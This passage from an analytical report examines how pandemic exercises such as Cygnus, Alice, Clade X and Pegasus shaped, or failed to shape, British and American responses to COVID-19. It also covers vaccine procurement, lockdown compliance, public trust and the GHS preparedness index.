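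There was little evidence that leaders in Britain were weighing other concerns, as their defenders claim. The Welsh Government did not assess how its restrictions affected different groups until two months into the lockdown. Scottish ministers said they had no time to assess the effect of closing schools. As late as November 2020, Simon Case, Britain's most senior civil servant, was asking for SAGE to estimate the wider health and social effects of the second lockdown. Ministers who hesitated in March could not have compared the harms of the virus with the harms of restrictions in any detail, because nobody had worked out the harms of restrictions.

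Leaders also imposed stricter rules than their advisers recommended. In September 2020 England limited gatherings to six people, including children. The next month, Vallance wrote in his notes that SAGE was "pushing" to exempt children. Wales and Scotland exempted younger children, but the UK government refused to do so in England. An official later said it wanted clear, simple rules, which is a real reason, although Helen Whately, then a health minister, saw no "robust rationale" for the refusal. Reasonable people can disagree about the decision because they can see what the government chose and why.

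Trump could have made the same kind of argument in March 2020. He could have accepted what his health officials said about the virus and told Americans that closing businesses would hurt them more. Instead, his administration told the public that the virus was less serious than those officials said, so people could not judge the trade-off he was making for them. The exercises before 2020 did not allow for a president who openly rejects expert advice or for one who plays down experts' warnings in public. Future exercises should allow for both, and evaluators should not count it as a failure when a president hears the advice, rejects it and explains why.

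## Whether governments acted on what exercises found

Exercise organizers also assume that somebody will read the after-action report and fix the gaps it describes. Britain provides the best test of that assumption. Its government ran two national exercises in 2016, one on influenza and one on a coronavirus, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later used its legal powers to obtain documents showing what officials did with the findings.

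### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus ran from October 18 to 20, 2016. Planning had begun in 2014, but the organizers postponed the exercise because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), more than 950 people took part, working as far as possible from the places they would use in a real pandemic and communicating by email and telephone. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies. England and Wales had 42 such forums, so most local planners did not take part.

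The organizers set the exercise in the seventh week of a fictional "swan flu" pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived. The three-day exercise centered on four COBR meetings. Serving ministers attended two of them. The health secretary chaired one and the minister for the Cabinet Office chaired the other.

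Public Health England concluded that Britain's command structures were sound but that its plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew 22 detailed lessons. The country needed a single description of who would do what, because the existing plans were spread across many documents and some referred to organizations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 flu pandemic, and those staff were leaving.

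On the first day, officials considered population triage, which means rationing hospital care according to who is most likely to benefit. They had a draft proposal, but nobody had prepared an explanation for the public. Hospitals also planned to free beds by moving patients into care homes, but local responders doubted that the homes could cope.

Like Crimson Contagion, Cygnus started about seven weeks into its fictional pandemic, so the players never had to try to stop the disease. The Foreign Office later pointed out another gap in the scenario, which assumed that Britons abroad would come home only for medical treatment and used "repatriation" to mean bringing back the dead.

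### Exercise Alice

Exercise Alice took place eight months earlier, on February 15, 2016. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, was worried about how the country would cope with a large outbreak of MERS. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a tabletop exercise with 32 participants from the health department, Public Health England and the National Health Service (NHS) in England. One participant was Chris Whitty, who succeeded Davies in 2019.

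In the scenario, 60 pilgrims return from Saudi Arabia apparently healthy. Ten days later, three of them go to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

The participants spent much of the day on subjects that would dominate 2020. They debated whether to make exposed people stay at home or only ask them to, whether hotels could house them, as in South Korea, and whether the law allowed anyone to hold them there. They did not settle these questions. They also found that nobody had a systematic way to take samples from people outside hospital. They ended with 12 actions, including a plan for quarantine, a way to scale up a MERS test, a live database of contacts and a briefing paper on what South Korea had done.

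All 21 participants who returned a feedback form agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim, but in the report's table of actions, the column for the person or organization responsible is blank.

The health department had commissioned the exercise, so it was responsible for assigning the actions, but according to Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), it never did. Christopher Wormald, the department's top civil servant, told the Inquiry that officials had partially completed some actions but not all of them. The unfinished actions included the paper on South Korea and the quarantine plan.

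The UK Health Security Agency, which took over from Public Health England (PHE), gives a more favorable account. In *Freedom of Information requests* (2022), a letter answering a member of the public, it reviewed each action. It reported that scientists had developed the test procedure and used it when a traveler brought MERS to Britain in August 2018, and that staff had written guidance on contacts and sampling. It said four actions were "not within PHE's remit", including the instructional video on protective equipment and the rules for sharing out scarce treatments.

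The two accounts are mostly consistent. On South Korea, Public Health England replied that screening travelers at ports had proved of little use, but did not say whether anyone had written the paper. On quarantine, it said that background research had gone into its guidance but that making quarantine compulsory was a matter for others. The agency seems to have done much of the technical work it could do alone, while the work that needed another body to act or decide went undone.

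### What happened to the 22 lessons

In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May chaired a ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards, which discussed Cygnus. The ministers agreed that officials should look at asking nonessential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and consider more radical ways to slow a disease. Nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hallett reports that the subcommittee never met again.

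The health department and the Cabinet Office jointly ran a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to handle the follow-up. Its work plan left out all three ideas ministers had just agreed to pursue. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but in April 2018 ministers extended the deadline by about a year. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its next meeting was on January 23, 2020, the day Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan.

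Matt Hancock, who became health secretary during this period, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because there was "a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". A busy minister could reasonably take the board's existence as a sign of progress, but to check, he would have needed to ask when it had last met.

By June 2020, officials had completed 8 of the 22 lessons, according to the government's own table of progress, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published. The table lists 6 others as partly addressed and 8 as still in progress.

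| What Cygnus called for | Status in the table | What officials had done |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers | Complete | Held the meetings, because COVID-19 had arrived |
| A way to ration hospital care in the worst case | Complete | Wrote internal briefing papers, but had not yet published guidance for hospitals |
| A decision on what the armed forces could contribute | Complete | Identified possible tasks, but left the decision until a pandemic came |
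| A study of how closing schools would affect society | Ongoing | Drafted a legal power to close schools |
| Room to expand social care | Paused, with some work ongoing | Wrote a policy paper and sent advice to council care directors, but had not issued the planned guidance for care providers |
| Clearer public messages | Paused | Agreed a draft strategy in 2018 |
| A plan for very large numbers of deaths | Ongoing | Discussed a draft in November 2019 |

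The count of eight is therefore generous. Hospital managers could not have rationed care in March 2020 using a briefing paper they had never seen. The entry on schools also helps explain why ministers closed schools in 2020 with little idea of the harm. After an exercise more than three years earlier, the government was told to study that harm, but officials prepared the power to close schools without finishing the study.

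Ministers gave the public a more favourable account. The UK government's explanatory page, *About Exercise Cygnus*, states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". Officials had started some work on nearly every lesson, so the statement is hard to call false, but it would reassure a reader who didn't know that much of the work had stopped.

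Scotland did better, with 14 of the 22 complete, but it still had not expanded social care or finished checking that protective masks fitted staff. Officials in Wales seem to have decided to wait for London to update the national flu strategy, which did not happen before the pandemic.

### Findings that officials did act on

Some of the follow-up was useful. After Cygnus, officials from across the UK drafted an emergency bill to relax rules that would get in the way during a flu pandemic. In 2020 the draft became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act. Officials also reviewed research contracts they could activate in an emergency, and one of these contracts paid for surveys of how the public was responding to government messages about COVID-19.

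An earlier exercise had an even more concrete result. In March 2015 England tested whether its four specialist hospital centers could handle Ebola. Each center was confident it could treat one patient but expected serious trouble with several. NHS England soon set up a program for dangerous infections, which created four two-bed centers for airborne diseases. Hallett counts the program as a success for small outbreaks, though it did not help with an epidemic that filled ordinary hospitals.

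These examples were all small. Government lawyers can draft a bill without hiring anyone, and eight hospital beds cost little relative to a national budget. Expanding social care, which officials flagged most consistently but never finished, would have meant persuading and paying thousands of mostly private providers. Exercises may well change practice when the fix is cheap and a few people can carry it out, though a handful of British cases can only suggest this.

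### A strategy for one disease

Officials could have carried out all 22 lessons and still have been badly prepared in 2020. None of the lessons is about testing, contact tracing or isolation. They concern what to do once a flu virus is everywhere, as did the government's 2011 strategy. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* describes that strategy as an attempt to soften the effects of a spread that planners considered inevitable, using antiviral drugs while they hoped for a quick vaccine. Hallett calls it Britain's only pandemic strategy and reports that ministers virtually abandoned it as soon as the real pandemic arrived.

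Completing the Cygnus work would probably have helped care homes, undertakers and the people writing public messages, but it would have done much less for ministers in February 2020, who needed tests and a plan for slowing the virus. Alice came closer to what they needed, but its organizers had imagined only a few hundred contacts. Hallett found that no one in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain would slow a new disease like Alice's that spread as widely as Cygnus's.

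She attributes part of this to groupthink among the government's scientific advisers, whose groups gave them too little freedom to disagree and who were challenged by few outsiders. Ministers in turn saw a narrow range of opinion and did not question it hard enough. Quarantine is the clearest example. In September 2016 the health department's board recognized that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would be very difficult. Officials had already begun to study how East Asian countries did it, but the department put the study on hold, and it was still on hold in 2020.

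Britain's exercises had looked at containing a coronavirus in 2003. That June, after the first British case of SARS, the government ran Exercise Shipshape, and the findings covered contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Exercise Goliath in Northern Ireland that December concluded that planners should talk more about preventing the initial spread. The country later narrowed its plans to flu, and the mild pandemic of 2009 gave officials what Hallett calls a false sense of security.

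### The same lessons across Europe

Britain was not unusual. *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* (Utheim, Gawad and colleagues, *Globalization and Health*, October 2023) collected the reports on 17 exercises that the European Commission organized between 2005 and 2018, along with two reviews from the 2009 flu pandemic. It sorted their 357 recommendations by subject and by who was supposed to act, then compared them with ten lessons that the Commission drew from COVID-19 in 2021.

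Eight of the ten lessons had already come up in earlier exercises. Exercises in 2005, 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2018 had led to calls for better surveillance or faster data sharing. After exercises in 2005, 2009, 2010 and 2018, organizers had recommended stronger supply chains or industry partnerships. From 2009 onwards, they had also recommended better ways to deal with misinformation.

The match is less impressive than it sounds because some of the Commission's lessons are very broad, such as the need for constant investment in preparedness, and a set of 357 recommendations would probably include something similar. The researchers also worked only from the reports, so they could not always tell whether anyone had fixed a problem. Repeated recommendations on the same subject are better evidence that a problem persisted, because an organizer who recommends better data sharing for the fifth time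 in 13 years is presumably still seeing poor sharing.

Only 6 of the study's 19 reports named the organization responsible for each recommendation, and none contained or led to an action plan. Many recommendations were vague or used passive wording that left out who should act. The teams that wrote them had no authority to make anyone carry them out.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Utheim and colleagues cite a review of reports on the anthrax attacks, SARS, the 2009 flu pandemic and Ebola that found the same weaknesses recurring, a pattern it called "lesson observed but not lesson learned". *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, which analyzed exercises around the world between 2016 and 2019, found weak command arrangements, poor infection control and trouble isolating patients, all of which recurred during COVID-19. Utheim and colleagues also cite a more hopeful 2019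 analysis, which concludes that reviews of real emergencies hold considerable promise for improving how organizations learn.

None of this shows how much exercises improve a response, because nobody has compared countries that ran them with similar countries that did not. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* still lists whether governments followed up on exercises, and if not, why, as a question for future research. Even the basic facts are incomplete. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, published in October 2026, reports that about half of the first 15 European countries assessed by outside experts held regular exercises.

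### Why the gaps stayed open

Hallett and the European researchers offer several explanations, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The best documented problem is that recommendations had no owner. The health department never assigned the actions from Exercise Alice, and 13 of the 19 European reports did not name an owner for every recommendation. Responsibility was hard to find in Britain's system as a whole. The BBC counted more than 60 boards and bodies on the Inquiry's diagram of who handled pandemics. But naming an owner was clearly not enough. The government's table lists one or more departments beside nearly every lesson from Exercise Cygnus, and a board with two chairs oversaw them.

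Those owners had too few staff. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, warned the national security adviser that the board's main problem was the health department's lack of resources. In Northern Ireland an official wrote in November 2019 that years of underinvestment had left the emergency planning branch "not fit for purpose". Services were short of money too. Sally Davies told the Inquiry that the NHS had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade, so planners could not count on spare beds. Still, much of the unfinished Cygnus work was guidance and plans, which would have needed a few more officials but no new hospitals.

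Officials moved to other emergencies, especially Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 Hammond's unit gave no-deal planning priority and paused nearly everything else. Officials in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also turned to no-deal planning, and Scotland's flu board stopped meeting for more than six months. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had pulled staff away from other work.

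Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, defended the switch. He told the Inquiry that the government's recruitment of about 15,000 extra people for Yellowhammer had left the country "match fit" for COVID-19. Officials had also learned a lot about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. The extra staff and medicines were surely useful, but they were a lucky by-product and did not produce a plan for care homes.

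The dates also show that no-deal planning cannot be the main cause. The board was already a year late in April 2018, and the planning grew sharply only in the second half of that year. Hallett concludes that officials would have missed the deadline even without that planning. The department had shelved its quarantine study even earlier, before Cygnus.

Secrecy probably did the most harm outside central government. Public Health England finished its report on Cygnus in July 2017, but the public first saw it in May 2020, when someone leaked it to The Guardian, according to BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals*. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got a copy only after another organization went to court in 2020. Private care home operators never got a chance to learn from the report, although their homes were to receive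 the hospital patients. Public Health England also reportedly refused at first to release details of Alice, citing national security, according to City A.M.'s *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*.

Mark Lloyd, the association's chief executive, told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". That is plausible, though easy to say in hindsight. Ministers had the findings, so secrecy does not explain why they failed to act. Hallett calls a lack of openness only a possible cause. She argues that publication might have brought pressure from people with a stake in the findings. A care home owner who had read the Cygnus report in 2017, for example, would have had good reason to write to a minister.

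Turnover made this worse. Britain had a new health secretary in 2018 and a new prime minister in 2019, and officials change jobs often. Each newcomer had to find out what earlier exercises had shown, without a central archive to consult.

### Exercise Pegasus

Three of the ten recommendations in Hallett's first report deal directly with exercises and their aftermath. She wants the UK's four governments to hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering everything from the first cases to repeated waves over several years. After any emergency exercise, they should publish a report within three months and, within six, an action plan that sets out who will do what. They should also report to their legislatures at least every three years on the risks they face and their progress. She suggests inviting a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the design of each exercise.

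The recommendation on publication probably matters more than the one for three-yearly exercises, though the exercises attract more attention. Britain had already held plenty of exercises. Hallett complains that governments concentrated on running them and writing reports until the reports "became an end in themselves". Another large exercise every three years could produce only another list of 22 lessons. A public action plan that names those responsible would at least let a member of Parliament ask a particular department why it had done nothing.

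Officials may soften a report if they know it will be published. The Cygnus report was unusually blunt, and its writers did not expect the public to see it soon.

In autumn 2025 the UK government held Exercise Pegasus. *Pandemic Preparedness* (UK Parliament, 2025), a ministerial statement, calls it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local resilience forums, businesses and academics. The scenario began on a fictional island and used a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

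The design addresses some of the criticisms of Cygnus. The three main exercise days, September 18, October 9 and October 30, covered the emergence of the disease, its containment and the effort to limit its effects. Participants therefore had to deal with the early phase that Cygnus had skipped. The disease was neither flu nor a coronavirus, so they could not simply follow the plan for the last pandemic. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

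Cygnus had tested people on plans that they had only just written or not yet finished, and this problem persisted. Before Exercise Pegasus, Marsh told NHS England's board in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that work on a Pandemic Response Plan was still under way.

The government has been slower to publish than Hallett wanted. Live play ended on November 5, 2025, so her three-month limit would have fallen in early February 2026. In January a minister told the House of Lords that evaluation was still going on and the full report would come the following winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government can reply that the exercise wasn't over until the recovery phase, and that publishing findings from the first three phases before the fourth might have spoiled it. But even counted from the summer, the three months would have ended by the autumn, before the report was due.

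In March 2026 the government replaced its 2011 flu strategy, nearly nine years after Public Health England's report on Cygnus had suggested reviewing it. The new strategy, UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, draws on early findings from Pegasus as well as on the Inquiry. In the accompanying announcement, UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the government promises services for large-scale testing and contact tracing and bigger stocks of the chemicals that tests need. It has now put money into testing, which Cygnus never examined, but COVID-19 did far more than Pegasus to bring that about.

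### The Lords report of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the National Resilience Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, published *Are we ready?*, a report on the country's readiness for emergencies. It covers cyberattacks, power cuts, sabotage and war as well as disease, so it contains little about whether officials have acted on Pegasus. The committee thinks that the government "appears complacent" and that most plans are out of date because they prepare for one emergency at a time, not several at once. No-deal planning and the pandemic nearly overlapped in this way.

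The committee also found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their names, most of them unconnected to each other. Hallett had described emergency planning as it stood in 2019 as a labyrinth, and the Lords still found overlap and duplication more than two years after her report. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists the committee's remedies, which include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a single national strategy with regularly tested plans, secure funding and legal duties for local resilience forums, and regular stress tests across industries.

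Hallett had instead proposed a Cabinet-level committee led by the prime minister or deputy prime minister. A leader at that level can order departments to act but has little time. May's subcommittee, for example, discussed Cygnus once and never met again. A dedicated minister would have the time but might lose arguments with the Treasury. Neither arrangement would stop a future government from moving the planners to more urgent work, unless some of them had to stay on pandemic work whatever else was happening.

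## The public, vaccines and the length of the crisis

The British government had not finished acting on most of the lessons of Cygnus when COVID-19 arrived, but it was vaccinating people less than eleven months after SAGE first met, ahead of every other country in Europe. The people who planned the exercises had not expected a vaccine so early. They had also misjudged the public, which at first accepted stricter rules than those in any plan and later split over masks.

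### When the exercises expected a vaccine

The players in Event 201 received a fact sheet on drugs and vaccines, *Medical Countermeasures* (Hosangadi, 2019), which said that a vaccine would probably take years and was unlikely to arrive in time to control the pandemic. This was a fair reading of the evidence in October 2019. Nobody had licensed a vaccine against any coronavirus, the candidates for SARS and MERS had never got past clinical trials, and some experiments suggested that a coronavirus vaccine might make the disease worse. The scenario relied instead on an invented HIV drug, with enough in stock to treat 26 million patients.

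Clade X was less consistent about vaccine timing. At the first meeting, staff said a vaccine would probably take more than 12 months. By the fourth meeting, five months into the outbreak, a company had a candidate. According to slides from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, there could be enough for 80 percent of Americans in another six to nine months. But the company could make only five million doses a month at first. At that rate, giving 80 percent of the population one dose each would have taken more than four years, so the estimate depended on a huge expansion of production.

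Business Insider reported that no vaccine was ready when the scenario ended, 20 months after the outbreak began. The center's first recommendation afterwards was that the United States should learn to make vaccines for new diseases "within months not years" (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018)).

In the real pandemic, regulators authorized the first vaccines about a year after doctors in Wuhan saw their first patients. Supply took longer, and in the spring of 2021 American officials expected to have enough doses for every adult by the end of May, about 17 months after those first cases. The real vaccine therefore came much sooner than in the ending of Clade X, but it reached most Americans later than the players had been told to expect in the fourth meeting.

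### Buying vaccines before anyone knew they worked

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department that aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. Between March and November, the government signed agreements with six companies, worth an estimated $12.8 billion, to develop vaccines and supply an initial 600 million doses. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) lists the production contracts.

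| Company | Contract signed | Price of the first 100 million doses | American authorization by March 27, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | August 2020 | $1 billion | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | None |
| Sanofi | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | None |
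| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | None |

The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer paid for its own development. The advance order guaranteed it a buyer, but the government owed it nothing until the FDA had authorized the vaccine and the company had delivered doses. Moderna received $430 million in April for trials and other development work, then payments for reaching milestones, whether or not the FDA authorized its vaccine. It could also earn an extra $3 a dose if authorization came by the end of January 2021, which it did.

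Companies normally test a vaccine on a few dozen people for safety, then on hundreds, then on thousands to see whether it prevents disease, and they stop to study the results between phases. During COVID-19 they overlapped the phases. One company told GAO that reviewing its data before the final phase took three weeks instead of the usual six months (GAO, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). Every company that had reached the final phase by January 2021 had started it before finishing the first phase. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. If a vaccine had failed, this would have wasted money but harmed nobody.

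Some of the time saved did involve scientific judgment. At least half of the six companies had not completed certain animal studies when they began testing on people. They relied partly on earlier vaccines made with the same platform, a method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus. All six still gathered early safety data from a small group before moving to large trials. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were about 95 percent effective, which was better than could reasonably have been expected.

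Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (April 2026) attributes Britain's success to decades of earlier research, including work on cancer vaccines, and to a temporary Vaccine Taskforce, the government's willingness to fund candidates that might fail, and a flexible regulator. Money alone would not have been enough. The exercises' organizers knew about the research but could not know that it was so close to producing results.

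Distribution went less smoothly. US state officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when, and GAO reported in February 2021 that Operation Warp Speed had not met its production goal. By March 27, though, US providers had given 147.8 million doses. Britain gave about 132 million in 2021. Hallett cites a study estimating that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023.

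### Lockdowns that nobody had planned

In October 2019, the month of Event 201, WHO published *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures*, its guidance on slowing an influenza pandemic without drugs or vaccines. It has chapters on isolating the sick, closing schools and workplaces, avoiding crowds and restricting travel, but none on ordering a whole population to stay at home. It advised against quarantining even people exposed to the virus. In its new guideline, WHO (2026) suggests voluntary quarantine for exposed people in severe epidemics, though it rates the evidence as very uncertain. American guidance before 2020 also relied mainly on voluntary measures.

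Clade X came closest to rehearsing a lockdown. Its players discussed whether the president should take over a quarantine in Massachusetts. Staff told them that a federal mass quarantine would be unprecedented, and that the federal government would have to deliver food and water, arrange legal hearings and decide how much force to allow.

Italy announced a national lockdown on March 9, 2020. India ordered 1.3 billion people to stay at home on March 24, with about four hours' notice. By early April, according to a count by the news agency AFP, governments had told or asked about 3.9 billion people, half the world's population, to stay at home.

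European experts had seen China lock down in January 2020. Neil Ferguson told The Times that December that he and his colleagues had thought Europe could not get away with a lockdown until Italy imposed one. They had underestimated what people in democracies would accept.

The British public largely accepted the lockdown. YouGov found 93 percent support the day after Johnson announced it. Google's location data showed that by March 29 visits to shops, restaurants and leisure venues had fallen 85 percent from their level at the start of the year, compared with 47 percent in the United States, where rules varied by state.

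Many people had also changed their behavior without an order. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses on either side of local borders where the rules differed. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. An exercise in which the public waits for government orders before changing its behavior would therefore have misrepresented March 2020.

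### Did people tire of the rules?

On March 9, 2020, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said the government was not yet imposing stricter measures because "if we go too early people will understandably get fatigued". A week later, more than 600 behavioral scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found that this idea of "behavioral fatigue" had no grounding in behavioral science.

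Surveys suggest that Britons kept to most of the rules for far longer than officials had expected, though the officials' fear was understandable because restrictions are unpleasant and people get bored and lonely. In January 2021, ten months after the first lockdown began, 96 percent of participants in a large University College London study said they were following most of the rules, the highest share since the previous April. People tend to overstate their compliance in such surveys, and this study did not use a random sample, so the trend is more informative than the level.

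*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. People relaxed their physical distancing somewhat after the first months, then became stricter again, while mask-wearing kept rising. There was some fatigue, but it was modest and reversible, and it was a poor reason to delay measures in March 2020.

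People complied much less with the rule to isolate when they had symptoms, which could cost them their wages. Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, found that only 43 percent of people with COVID-19 symptoms said they had fully isolated, and 18 percent said they had requested a test. About 70 percent of people had said they intended to comply. People in financial hardship and people with dependent children were less likely to comply. Britain's statutory sick pay was then £95.85 a week. Exercise organizers could learn more by asking players who will pay a cleaner to stay at home than by asking how long the public's patience will last.

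### Trust and masks

Trust in the British government fell faster than compliance. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that the share of people who trusted the government for information about the virus fell from 67 percent in mid-April 2020 to 48 percent in late May. Part of the fall followed the news on May 22 that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles to Durham during the lockdown. Johnson kept him in his job. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) found that confidence in the government dropped in England from May 22, with no comparable drop in Scotland or Wales.

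Americans' views of public health officials divided by party during 2020. In March, 84 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that officials such as those at the CDC were doing a good or excellent job. By August, the figure had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans but had hardly changed among Democrats, at 72 percent.

Masks became the most visible sign of this division. The organizers of Clade X had planned for a shortage of masks, but had not anticipated that people would refuse to wear them. By the exercise's fourth meeting, public demand for masks was surging, and states had sent the National Guard to protect pharmacies and hospitals.

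Officials contributed to the confusion. Early in 2020 the CDC advised healthy people not to wear masks, partly to save supplies for hospitals, and on April 3 it recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. Trump announced the new advice and said he would not follow it. In June, Pew found that 76 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans wore a mask in shops all or most of the time. By August the figures were 92 and 76 percent. Democrats were more likely to wear masks, but most Republicans did too, despite Trump's reluctance.

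Opposition also became organized. In April 2020 protesters used their cars to block the streets around Michigan's capitol, Trump tweeted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!", and armed demonstrators later entered the building. In early 2022 truck drivers opposed to vaccine rules occupied the center of Ottawa for about three weeks. The exercises had included a different kind of unrest. In Clade X, people looted, blamed immigrants and brought down several governments, apparently because they feared the disease. In none of the exercises did players face a movement whose members thought the government was exaggerating the danger.

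The players in Event 201 discussed false information and proposed countering it with a central source of reliable news, according to Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?* Such a source helps confused people who trust the authorities, but does little for those who distrust whoever runs it. Hallett found that lack of trust in authority, as well as false claims online, contributed to lower vaccine uptake in poorer areas of Britain and in some ethnic minority communities.

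Even so, almost 87 percent of adults in England had received at least one vaccine dose by July 2021. An exercise that assumed either universal trust or a population in revolt would have been wrong.

### After the eighteenth month

The Event 201 scenario ended at 18 months, a point the real pandemic reached around June 2021. By then Johns Hopkins University had recorded about 600,000 deaths in the United States. When it stopped counting in March 2023, the total was 1.12 million. Nearly half of the recorded American deaths came after the 18-month point, and most of those later deaths came when vaccines were widely available.

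The organizers had expected the disease to persist after that, but Stern points out that the exercises did not allow for a virus that kept evolving. The Delta variant became dominant in the United States around the beginning of July 2021. Omicron, which scientists in southern Africa identified that November, readily infected people who had been vaccinated or had already had the disease. WHO did not end the international emergency until May 2023, more than three years after declaring it.

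A longer crisis also changes the decisions. In the winter of 2021, ministers had to ask people to take a third dose and decide whether to bring back rules they had already lifted. By then the public trusted them less, and their earlier promises were on record. Simulating three years in a morning would be impractical, but organizers could start a session in the second year and give each player a list of their government's earlier promises.

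### Governments that did some things well

The American and British governments each handled some parts of the pandemic badly and others well, so the record does not support replacing the diligent officials of the old exercises with incompetent ones. The Trump administration presided over the testing failure and pushed the CDC aside, but it also ran Operation Warp Speed. Johnson's government locked down late twice and wasted almost £10 billion on protective equipment, but it also backed several vaccines early and delivered them quickly.

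The difference lay partly in the tasks. Officials buying vaccines had a clear goal and experienced companies to work with, and they asked nothing of the public until they had vaccines to offer. They also expected some vaccines to fail, so Washington backed six companies using three kinds of technology, whereas for testing it had relied on a single design from a small research laboratory, with no backup plan. Lockdowns, by contrast, imposed definite harm on voters to prevent a larger harm they could not yet see, and the leaders who had to decide on them were often divided or distracted.

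Politics sometimes helped public health. The US president faced an election in November 2020, so he had a strong reason to want a vaccine quickly, and he gave the program money and priority. The same wish to see the crisis over led him to play down the virus in March. An exercise that gave its president this motive, without making the character foolish, could have produced both the early neglect and the rapid vaccine program.

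## Preparedness indices and COVID-19 deaths

Exercise organizers had to imagine how officials would behave in a pandemic. Preparedness index designers mostly avoided this by counting what a country had, such as laboratories, laws, trained staff and written plans. Once COVID-19 had spread, researchers could compare those counts with deaths in nearly every country, and they have argued about the results since 2020.

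### How the GHS Index scores a country

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built the GHS Index with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. For the 2019 edition, researchers used public documents and existing data to answer 140 questions, yes-or-no where possible, about each of 195 countries. They grouped the answers into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators and six categories, each with a score from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average of the six categories, using weights from a panel of 21 experts.

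*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) lists the category scores for most rich countries. Three of them illustrate the arithmetic.

| Category | Weight | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Early detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
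| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| Compliance with international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Overall score | | 83.5 | 77.9 | 54.0 |
| World rank | | 1 | 2 | 35 |

Multiplying each American score by its weight and adding the results gives 13.5 + 18.9 + 15.3 + 12.3 + 13.5 + 10.0 = 83.5. New Zealand scored 29.5 points lower, and early detection accounts for nearly 12 of those points. The two countries were one point apart on risk environment, the category to which the experts gave the smallest weight. That category covers matters such as political stability, the quality of government and public confidence in it.

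A country earns points for having a plan, whether or not anyone would carry it out. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries, lists the weights inside each category. Emergency planning makes up 15.7 percent of the rapid response category, and exercising the plans makes up 13.7 percent. Rapid response is 19.2 percent of the total, so a country could earn about 3.0 points overall for its planning and 2.6 for its exercises. A researcher can confirm from a ministry's website that a plan exists and that officials rehearsed it, but not whether a president would follow it.

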